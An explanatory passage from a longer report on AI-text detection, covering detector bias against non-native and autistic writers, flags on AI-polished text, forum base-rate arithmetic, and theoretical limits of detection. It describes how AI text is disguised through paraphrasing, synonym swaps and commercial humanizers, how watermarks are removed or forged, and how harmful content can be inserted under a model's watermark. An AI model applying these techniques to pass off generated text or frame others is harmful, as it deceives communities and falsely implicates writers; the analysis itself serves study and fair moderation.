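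The person who chooses the excerpt can also make a false positive more likely. A 5,000-word essay contains 100 separate 50-word passages. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human passages of that length, an accuser who tests all 100 will find two flagged passages on average in an essay written entirely by a person. Showing only those two would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

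## Whose writing is wrongly flagged, and what about human text edited with AI?

A detector with a low average false positive rate can still have a high one for a particular group of writers. In 2023, several detectors flagged most of the essays in a set written by non-native English speakers. The leading commercial detectors of 2026 seem to have closed most of the gap between native and non-native writers, at least for longer texts. But they often flag human writing that a language model has polished, and whether that is a mistake depends on what a community forbids.

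### The 2023 study of non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

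The likely cause is that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and simpler sentences. Language models can predict such text more easily, which gives it lower perplexity, and many detectors of that period treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the vocabulary. When they had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Liang and colleagues warned that non-native writers might need AI to avoid being accused of using it.

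The widely known 61% figure comes from seven early detectors, most of them built on GPT-2, and 91 essays from one website. The two groups of writers differed in more than their first language. One group was preparing for or taking a language test, and the other consisted of schoolchildren doing a different task. A later team found a similar gap but could not tell whether language or essay length had caused it.

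### Has the gap closed?

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, made a fairer comparison by running 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of whom were still learning English. Twelve of the detectors gave the English learners higher AI scores on average, but the gap was usually small. It was below 0.05 for 13 detectors and between 0.13 and 0.18 for the other three. Desklib, by far the most accurate of the 16 in a separate test, had a gap of 0.001. In general, the more accurate detectors showed less bias.

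Seven detectors gave significantly higher scores to non-White English learners than to other pupils, but only one did so for White English learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because there were nearly eight times as many non-White English learners, and a larger sample makes a small gap easier to detect.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) reported a larger gap for Desklib on similar essays, with a "recall" of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other pupils. Recall normally means the share of AI texts that a detector catches, but the paper says it evaluated only human texts. It doesn't clearly define the measure. If "recall" here means the share of human essays that Desklib passed as human, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the others.

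Correcting someone's English can also affect the result in either direction. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays, before and after professional editors had revised them. The editing company, where one of the three researchers works, forbids its editors to use AI for rewriting. On documents from before ChatGPT, with a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, the results included:

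| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The study has no native writers for comparison, so it can't measure bias against non-native ones. The very high rates are also partly due to the threshold, which Park and colleagues did not adjust for each detector. But they compared two versions of the same document, so differences in author or subject can't explain the changes. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, richer vocabulary made the text less predictable. A professional editor mostly corrects errors and unnatural phrases, which can make a text more predictable. Park and colleagues suggest this is why scores rose for detectors that rely on token statistics.

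*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors, like the older statistical ones, largely measure how typical a text's wording is. If so, we can expect some bias to remain, because developers can't simply remove the property that causes false flags when the detector also needs it to recognise AI text. The argument doesn't show how large that bias must be, and the results for commercial detectors suggest that it can be small.

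The best independent evidence on those comes from the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. Of the 7,462 applicants, about half came from outside the United States and 1,580 reported scores from an English test. The researchers found no evidence that international applicants or test-takers had a higher false positive rate. They don't report each group's rate, though, and the comparison can't rule out a small gap. If half of the test-takers applied before ChatGPT and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, that would be only about eight people. A gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious, but the researchers might have missed a rate twice that of other applicants.

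The companies' own tests also support this. Pangram reports that it flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays and 0.02% of a larger collection of second-language texts over 300 words. It also quotes GPTZero as flagging 1.1% of the TOEFL essays, or one essay, although GPTZero labelled another 6.6% as possibly containing AI text. These essays have been public since 2023, so developers have had time to correct their detectors' errors on them. Even without such corrections, flagging none of 91 texts would only support a false positive rate below about 3%.

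Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection software, likewise claims no significant bias against English learners. But Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that this applied only to texts of at least 300 words, Turnitin's suggested minimum, and that the company did find a significant difference for shorter texts. That result dates from 2023, but most forum comments are shorter than 300 words, and neither the admissions essays nor Pangram's larger test covers such comments.

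### Posts from autism forums

Chambers and Kelley studied autistic writers, some of whom had reported being falsely accused of using AI. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums where people write similar first-person accounts. They took only one post from each user and left out posts of under 1,000 characters. Then they ran the posts through OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 text.

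The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a statistically significant but small difference of five posts in every 1,000.

Chambers and Kelley inferred which writers were autistic from the forum they posted in, although anyone can post there and many autistic people post elsewhere. They argue that such mistakes would blur the difference between the groups, so the true gap may be larger. But the two sets of forums also discuss different subjects, which may account for some of the gap. Some posts dated from as late as 2024 and could contain AI text. Low perplexity, the usual explanation, doesn't fit because perplexity was about the same in both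 groups, and if anything slightly higher in the autism forums.

The choice of detector is a more serious limitation. The same detector flagged 93% of the unedited documents in Park and colleagues' study but less than 2% of these posts. Its results evidently depend heavily on the text or on how researchers run it, so they are weak evidence of whether Pangram or GPTZero flags autistic writers at a different rate. Testing current detectors on writers with a known diagnosis would be much more informative.

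Changing the detection software would not prevent every unequal accusation. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which about twice as many Black teenagers as White or Latino ones said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Yet in Stowe and colleagues' tests, detectors were generally less likely to flag essays by Black pupils. Schools may have used detectors other than those tested, but teachers' own suspicions could also explain the difference. Gilbert's account of accusations on r/AskHistorians is also about human judgement.

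### Human text that a model has polished

All of these studies compare people by who they are, which *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes as a recurring limitation of research on detector fairness. How someone produced a text can matter more, especially if they used a language model to improve a draft.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each one, then ran all the versions through Pangram and GPTZero with a threshold of 0.5. The shares flagged were:

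| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Gemini rewrites the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Gemini rewrites it after also reading the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini writes a new abstract from the article alone | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

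Only the zeros in the top row are clearly false positive rates. Karr and colleagues had no record of how the abstracts were written, so they used proxy labels, counting every original as human and every Gemini version as AI. For abstracts that Gemini had only rewritten, they also calculated the rates with the rewrites labeled as human. Pangram flagged 80.1% of recent abstracts after a rewrite, which is a detection rate if those texts count as AI (with 19.9% missed) and a false positive rate if they count as human.

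Karr and colleagues call the rewriting "light", but their prompt went beyond correcting grammar. It asked Gemini to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human. By contrast, Pangram labelled only 3.1% of the polished peer reviews in Saha and colleagues' study "AI". That study counted "mixed" verdicts separately, while Karr and colleagues counted any score of 0.5 or more, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, the 80% figure may not apply to someone who only asks a chatbot to fix the commas.

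The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because some of the authors probably used AI, which would make those flags correct. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry, and Karr and colleagues advise institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. They found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher scores. But that analysis mixed originals with Gemini's versions, so it can't show that a theologian's own long words cause false flags. Neither detector flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015, including 74 in theology, so the field's normal style can't explain the recent flags on its own. The experiment can't show whether theologians now use AI more than chemists do or their own writing has changed in a way that confuses the detectors.

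AI editing made human essays much less likely to be flagged in Liang and colleagues' 2023 test, but with the detectors of 2026 it makes human abstracts much more likely to be flagged. A non-native writer who polishes a post with a chatbot to avoid a false accusation may now be making one more likely.

### Is a flag on polished text an error?

Some communities object to AI authorship, meaning that a model supplied the substance of a post. For them, a flag on a human draft polished with AI is a false positive. Karr and colleagues agree, arguing that a detector responds to traces of a model in the wording, which do not show whose ideas and analysis the text contains. An institution that forbids all AI editing denies help to multilingual and inexperienced writers. One that permits editing but relies on a detector will punish people for permitted editing, while people who disguise fully generated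 text may escape. The German historian on r/AskHistorians is in the same position, although the experiment did not include translation.

Other communities object to AI wording, regardless of who had the ideas. The master's programme in Isley and colleagues' study required applicants to complete their applications personally and in English. It had banned outside writing and translation help before ChatGPT existed, and extended the ban to generative AI in 2023. An admissions essay is partly a sample of the applicant's writing, and it stops being one when a model rewrites it. The same reasoning applies on r/WritingPrompts, where members come to practise. Under a rule like this, it is correct to flag a draft polished with AI. GPTZero's definition of its "AI" label also includes human text that AI has rewritten.

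The rule can change a detector's error rates completely. Suppose that a forum receives 100 posts that people wrote alone, 100 that people wrote and a model polished, and 100 that a model wrote. If Pangram flags them at the rates for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, it flags none of the human posts, 64 of the polished ones and 97 of the generated ones:

| | Forum that bans AI wording | Forum that bans AI authorship |
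|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts flagged | 0 of 100 | 64 of 200, or 32% |
| Forbidden posts missed | 39 of 200, or about 20% | 3 of 100 |

All 161 flags are correct on the forum that bans AI wording, but on the forum that bans AI authorship, 64 of the 161 (40%) are against people who followed the rules. Raising the threshold would not help much. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent rewritten abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%.

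A ban on AI wording is therefore much easier to enforce with a detector, but that doesn't make it the better rule for every community. The ban also affects some groups more than others, even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Most of those flags were probably correct, and the programme had banned AI for all applicants. Still, a forum with the same rule should expect many of the people it sanctions to be non-native speakers.

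A forum that bans only AI authorship needs evidence that a detector can't provide. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, the writer's account of any AI use and their explanation of the work. A student may have all of these for an essay, but someone who typed a comment into a reply box usually has no draft to show.

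## How far does detection fall when text is disguised, and is there a limit in principle?

Detectors work best on text that nobody has tried to disguise. In a 2026 test, three commercial products caught nearly all AI text written from a plain request, but missed 10% to 18% of the texts in which a model imitated a particular author. Software that disguises AI text can lower the detection rate much further, and watermarks become harder to detect as the wording changes. Mathematicians and computer scientists have also studied whether detection must eventually fail. They have found limits, but how strict these are depends on how closely machine text resembles human text.

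### Imitating an author

Epoch AI, a research group, published the 2026 test in July. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, all from before 2022 and divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author. One imitated the author's style from samples, and the other answered a short request for a piece on the same topic. That gave 297 AI passages of each kind.

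| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Imitated fiction was much easier to detect than imitated science. Pangram missed 1 of 99 fiction passages, and Originality.ai missed 5. However, Originality.ai also wrongly flagged about 10% of the human-written fiction, which accounted for 16 of its 19 false positives.

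The more detailed results are based on few passages. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini (48%) and 4 of 33 by Claude. With so few passages, its true miss rate for Gemini could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds. The test also covered only one kind of disguise, one length of text, and the detectors available in June 2026.

Epoch AI counted a text as caught only if the detector labelled it "AI", so a "mixed" verdict was a miss. Counting "mixed" as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. It would have added no false accusations in this test, because neither detector called any of the human passages mixed. But for the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, acting on "mixed" verdicts led to many more false accusations.

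Further training can make imitation much harder to detect. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared models that were only prompted with models given extra training on an author's work. Pangram flagged 97% of the texts from the prompted models and 3% of those from the models with extra training. Few forum members would train a model to write a comment, but the result shows that a detector's success with ordinary chatbots doesn't extend to every language model.

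### Automatic rewriting

A person can also have software reword a finished AI text. If the software is an ordinary language model, the open detectors lose relatively little accuracy. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. Fast-DetectGPT then caught 91% of AI texts as first written and 78% after the same model had rewritten them. For Binoculars, the figures were 94% and 83%.

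*Attacking Only Half the Data* found a similarly small loss with an older paraphrasing model, which reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 68%. The paper attributes this to the paraphraser leaving its own traces on the text instead of removing those of the original model. Replacing words with synonyms instead lowered the rate to 30%, because it swaps predictable words for less predictable ones. The study's two trained classifiers lost fewer percentage points, but they had caught less than a quarter of the unaltered AI texts.

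Perrone and Romano also had models rewrite human texts. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31% of the rewrites and Binoculars 15%. These low rates are an advantage for a forum that bans AI authorship but permits polishing, since Pangram flagged most of the rewritten abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study. But the two open detectors would miss most such rewrites on a forum that bans AI wording.

Commercial services that promise to make AI text look human are a more serious problem for detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 of them, using 33 AI-written texts that included essays, news articles and discussion-board posts. Seven commercial detectors scored every rewritten text for how likely it was to be human-written. The average score ranged from 0.13 for the least effective service to 0.96 for the most, so some of these services barely work and others fool most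 detectors.

The rewriting also damages the content. Twenty of the original texts contained a number, a date, a person's or organisation's name, or a quoted phrase that software could check. Depending on the service, rewriting changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those texts. Many of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks that weren't actual quotations, but numbers and names alone still changed in 11% to 58% of the texts that had any. A rewritten answer about history could therefore have a lower AI score but a wrong date. The two services that fooled detectors least also altered details in about half of the texts.

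A detector's results depend on which software was used to disguise the text. Pangram largely withstood a rewriting tool in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test, but its average score fell to 0.03 or 0.04 after automatic rewriting in the 2026 study by Karr and colleagues. Detector developers can respond by training on rewritten text. *one pager brief on pangram labs* reproduces the company's figures for an earlier model, which detected 73% of rewritten texts before such training and 94% afterwards. The makers of rewriting software can then adapt, so detection rates for disguised text go out of date faster than those for ordinary text.

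### Watermarks after editing and translation

Watermarks lose strength for a different reason. SynthID-Text calculates each token's scores from the four tokens before it. A token therefore keeps its evidence only if it and those four neighbours all survive. Suppose that someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random. The share of tokens that still carry the mark is

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

The average score's excess over chance shrinks to 24% of its original size. Because the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the text's length, the test would need about 18 times as much text to reach the same confidence. With a green-list watermark that uses only one preceding token, 0.75², or 56%, of the tokens still carry evidence, so the test needs only about three times as much text. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more of the text intact than random changes would.

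Detection also falls sharply in practice. According to the headline of Rijo's article on OpenAI's watermark, detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words change.

Paraphrasing can remove a watermark almost completely. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested an early green-list watermark on passages of about 300 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99% of the watermarked passages before they were paraphrased and about 10% after several rounds of automatic paraphrasing. Human raters judged that 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. The watermark and the models used are now old, but every scheme that depends on exact sequences of tokens has the same weakness.

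Translation is harder still, because it replaces every word. A watermark can survive it only if the pattern depends on something that translation preserves, such as meaning. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) uses two models to convert text into numbers representing its meaning, and derives the watermark from those numbers instead of the exact words. In the paper's own tests, this watermark was easier to detect than any of its competitors after translation, and about as easy to detect after paraphrasing. The paper still describes translation and paraphrasing as major challenges, and notes that meaning-based watermarks usually reduce text quality or require extra computing.

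### Forged watermarks

A watermark can also appear in text the model didn't write. Sadasivan and colleagues collected a large amount of output from a small watermarked model and used it to estimate, without the key, which common words were on its green lists. A person could then use those estimates to write text that tested as watermarked. The scheme based each list on only the preceding token, which makes the pattern easier to learn than if the lists depended on several tokens.

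*DualGuard* (2025) describes another kind of forgery, in which someone inserts harmful content into watermarked text without needing to know the watermark's pattern. The watermark often survives, as it did when Feng and colleagues reversed the meaning of a passage, so the model appears to have written the insertion. Designers face a conflict, because a watermark that survives innocent edits also survives malicious ones. *DualGuard* adds a second signal intended to reveal this kind of tampering.

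Forgery matters to an accused writer because a positive watermark test looks like very strong evidence. If only one unmarked text in 30,000 reaches the threshold by chance, few moderators would believe a denial. But that figure doesn't account for someone forging the watermark on purpose.

On most forums, an accuser has little chance to do this, since a moderator can test the post exactly as it appears under the member's name. The risk is greater when other people have handled the text, as with a wiki article that anyone can edit or a copy that the accuser supplies. The EU's Code of Practice requires a signed test result, which would show which text the provider tested, but not who had changed it beforehand. People who did use AI can also exploit the possibility of forgery by claiming that someone else planted the mark.

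A provider's log of its model's output is even easier to misuse. In an example from Sadasivan and colleagues, a teacher asks a model to paraphrase a student's essay. The log then contains a close match to the essay, so a search would make the student look guilty. Timestamps in the log would help only if the student could prove that the essay was older.

### A ceiling on every detector

These experiments test particular detectors, and a better one might catch text that these miss. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore asked how well the best possible detector could do.

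A human source and a machine source each produce every possible text with some probability. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between their probabilities of producing a text in the set. It is 0 if the two sources' probabilities are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

For example, suppose that only four posts are possible:

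| Post | Probability from a person | Probability from a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The machine writes C or D with probability 0.5, and a person does with probability 0.3. No other set of posts has a larger gap, so TV is 0.2. A detector that flags C and D catches half of the machine's posts but also flags 30% of the human ones. If both sources are equally common, it is wrong 40% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the lowest possible error in this case as ½(1 − TV), which is also 40%, so no detector can do better with these four posts.

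Sadasivan and colleagues state their limit in terms of AUROC, a common measure of detector performance. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts flagged as the detector's threshold changes.

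The limit follows from the definition of TV. If a detector flags a share x of human texts, it can catch at most x + TV of machine texts, and never more than all of them. The area under that highest possible curve is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When TV is 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. In the four-post example, the best detector reaches 0.61. The same reasoning limits how much a detector can catch at a false positive rate of 1%:

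| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more to a community that wants to avoid false accusations. A detector limited to an AUROC of 0.875 might miss half of all AI text at a strict threshold. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, paraphrasing raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered the share of AI text it caught at a 1% false positive rate.

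### Why good detectors don't contradict the bound

The bound is a theorem, so no improvement in detectors can overturn it, but it doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that better models imitate human writing more closely, which would shrink TV over time. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and describes detection as temporary, on the grounds that training is meant to make model output converge with human text.

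The evidence for this assumption is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues couldn't measure TV for real text directly because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared how often each sequence of groups appeared in human text and in GPT-2 output. The estimated distance fell as the GPT-2 models got larger. But this grouping hides most differences in wording, so the true distance could be much greater and might not have fallen at all.

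Test results give a better estimate of TV today. A detector that flags a share x of human texts can catch at most x + TV of machine texts, so TV must be at least the share of machine texts it catches minus x. Pangram caught all of Epoch AI's plain AI passages and flagged no human ones, so TV for that material must be close to 1. For the imitations, TV was at least about 0.9, and for the scientific imitations at least about 0.75. Sampling error makes these figures approximate, but they are far above the small distances at which detection becomes hopeless.

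One reason is that companies train chatbots to do more than imitate people. They first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram usually classified text from base models as human, but not text from the same models after the second stage. Detectors seem to rely heavily on patterns that models acquire in that stage, which future chatbots may not have.

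A detector can fail on disguised text without having reached the mathematical limit. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on passages from US government agencies and on AI versions that a model had rewritten to look human. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the human passages, four detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the disguised texts. The fifth, a general-purpose model called Jev that chooses between stated options, caught 57% of the same texts, so the other four had missed differences that could be detected. Jev was still not ready to judge forum members, because at a threshold of 0.5 it labeled 24% of the human passages as AI.

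*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the theory also treats all human text as coming from one known source, although people write very differently from one another. A chatbot's writing may differ greatly from the average forum member's but only slightly from that of a member with a formulaic style. A detector with excellent overall results could then do badly on that member's posts, and a moderator could not tell this from the published error rates.

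### Many posts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion. A single text may contain too little evidence, but a social media account usually has many posts. If human and machine text differ at all, it is possible to identify the source from enough independent samples. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources, so halving the distance means collecting four times as many texts.

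Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of a person's, which gives a TV of 0.2. With a single post, a detector limited to a 1% false positive rate can't catch more than 21% of the machine's posts. With 100 posts from each account, the feature appears in an average of 60 posts for machine accounts and 40 for human ones. A detector that flags accounts with the feature in at least 52 posts would wrongly flag about 1% of human accounts and catch about 96% of machine accounts.

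Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar improvement in an experiment. When a simple classifier examined two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Longer texts also improved detection, even after paraphrasing had made it harder.

The calculation assumes that an account's posts are independent and all come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that a detector needs more posts when they depend on one another. Neither case covers a member who writes most posts personally and generates a few with AI, because no single label is right for the whole account.

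Differences between people cause a more serious problem. If a human member uses the feature in 60% of posts, their record will look more like a machine's with every new post. More text corrects for random variation within an account, but it can't correct a detector that mistakes someone's personal style for AI. The many-samples argument therefore works best for finding automated accounts that post heavily. It doesn't help a moderator judge a newcomer's first comment, and it could make a false accusation against a regular member seem more certain.

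### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

A watermark avoids the problem of shrinking TV, because the key makes the model's text statistically different from human text even if the two read alike. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their ceiling can be close to 1 for a watermarked model. It is not yet known whether a determined attempt to remove this difference would succeed.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish two kinds of watermark. A weak one has to survive only specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. A strong one has to survive anything that an attacker with limited computing power can do, unless the attacker makes the text much worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

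1. The attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original request.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, after enough repetitions, can lead to almost any other good answer.

The proof relies on the watermark's low false positive rate. If the test rarely flags unmarked text, only a small share of all possible good answers can count as watermarked. An attacker who keeps making small changes and rejects any that lower the quality will almost certainly end up with a good answer that is unmarked. The final text can differ in meaning from the original. In Zhang and colleagues' example, it only has to be an essay that would get the same grade.

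They also tried this on three watermarks and lowered the average scores to levels that unmarked text often reaches. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the two assumptions and found that neither held well. Even after hundreds of changes, language models could always identify which of two starting texts a rewritten version came from, so the result still depended on the starting text. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure that balances missed and mistaken approvals. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

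Results varied widely around these averages. One combination of attack and watermark had a success rate of nearly half even after the human review, while others had a rate of zero. Only ten volunteers judged the quality, and they saw at most 20 texts for each combination. The experiment also used language models from early 2025 to judge the changes. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that their assumptions would become easier to meet as models improved, so the low success rates may rise.

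The theorem does not rule out watermarks that catch people who copy and paste a chatbot's answer or edit it lightly. Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks can still make cheating and misinformation more expensive or less convenient. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that people determined to hide their use of AI may not need to remove a watermark if they have an equally capable model of their own.

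## What do error rates mean when millions of posts are checked?

Disguised text raises a detector's false negative rate. A platform that checks every post also has to consider the false positive rate, because a detector with a very low rate can still wrongly flag many human posts when it checks millions of them.

If a forum receives 1,000,000 posts a day and 1% are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of AI text will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 AI posts. If its false positive rate is 1%, it will also flag 9,900 of the 990,000 human posts. It classifies 98.9% of all posts correctly, yet more than half of its 18,900 flags are wrong. At one minute per flag, volunteers would need 315 hours to review each day's flags.

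With a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is what Pangram claims, the detector would flag only 99 human posts. The flags also become more reliable when more of the posts are AI-generated:

| Base rate | False positive rate | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
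| 10% | 0.01% | 90,000 | 90 | 99.9% |

If b is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the last column is

b × (1 − FNR) / [b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR]

When false positives are rare, the false negative rate has little effect on the share of flags that are correct. In the second row, a detector that caught only half of the AI posts would still be right in 98% of its flags. A community that mainly wants to avoid false accusations can therefore set a high threshold and accept that it will miss more AI posts.

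Even in that row, 99 false flags a day add up to about 36,000 a year. Jabarian and Imas's results suggest a false-flag rate of roughly 1 in 80 for very short texts. At that rate, the forum would wrongly flag about 12,400 posts a day.

The table also shows why a verdict of "98% AI-generated", the example in *Who Wrote This?*, can't be read as the probability that AI wrote the text. With a false positive rate of 1%, a flag is right 48% of the time on one forum and 91% on the other. A score that a detector calculates from the text alone can't match both figures.

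### One member, 200 posts

False flags also accumulate over a member's time on the forum. If someone writes 200 posts without AI and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − FPR)²⁰⁰

If a detector's errors are independent, a person who writes 200 posts has an 87% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once at a false positive rate of 1%, and a 2% chance at 0.01%. At the higher rate, a forum that banned people after a single flag would eventually lose most of its regular human members.

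The errors aren't really independent, because detectors respond to style, and a person's style persists from one post to the next. In the documents that Park and colleagues studied, heavier editing went with larger changes in score. A detector that misclassifies someone's normal style as AI will probably make the same error on their other posts.

A detector can have the same published false positive rate on two forums but spread its errors very differently among their members. Suppose each forum has 1,000 human members who write 200 posts apiece, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of posts, or about 2,000 on each forum. On the first forum, every post has the same 1% chance of being flagged. About 866 members get at least one flag, and only about one member gets eight or more. On the second forum, 20 members write in a style that the detector flags half the time, and it never flags anyone else.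 Those 20 members get about 100 flags each.

The admissions essays give some idea of where real detectors fall between these extremes. Pangram labelled 2.8% of the 2022 essays "AI" or "mixed". Applicants submitted about five essays each, so independent errors would have affected about 13% of applicants. Isley and colleagues report 11.9%, so flags fell on the same people slightly more often than chance would predict. But five essays are a small sample of anyone's writing, and an average over thousands of applicants could hide a few people who are flagged very often.

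A moderator can reduce random errors by judging the whole account. Suppose a forum acts only when the detector has flagged at least 10 of a member's 200 posts. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, the rule would affect about 1 innocent member in 25,000. It would still catch almost everyone who generated 20 of their 200 posts, because the detector would flag about 18 of them. Someone who generated only two or three would nearly always escape, and the forum would have to wait a long time before it could judge a new account.

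The rule doesn't protect the 20 members whose style the detector often mistakes for AI, because they would all be far over the limit. If such a member was active before ChatGPT was released, a moderator can also run the detector on their posts from that time. If it flags those just as often, it is probably reacting to the person's style. Newer members have no posts from that time to check.

### Estimating the total

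To work out how reliable its flags are, a forum needs the base rate. A detector can help to estimate it, even if it is often wrong about single posts. If s is the true share of AI text, the flagged posts consist of AI posts that the detector caught and human posts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = s × (1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR

Solving for s gives

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

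Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

In the forum's first example, the detector flagged 18,900 of 1,000,000 posts, or 1.89%, which is nearly twice the true share. The formula gives

(0.0189 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.01) = 0.0089 / 0.89 = 0.01

The forum recovers the correct figure of 1%, although more than half of the flags behind it are wrong.

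The forum has to know the error rates, though. If it believed the false positive rate was 1.5% instead of 1%, it would estimate that 0.4% of posts were AI-generated. The same mistake would matter much less if AI text were common. If 30% of posts were AI-generated, the estimate would be 29.6%.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) gives a real example of a low share of AI text. Its detector had a false positive rate of 1.70% on Reddit, but flagged only about 1.30% of the Reddit texts from January to November 2022, so the formula would produce a negative share. The detector's errors could account for all the flags, and there was probably little or no AI text to find.

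### How much of the web is AI-generated?

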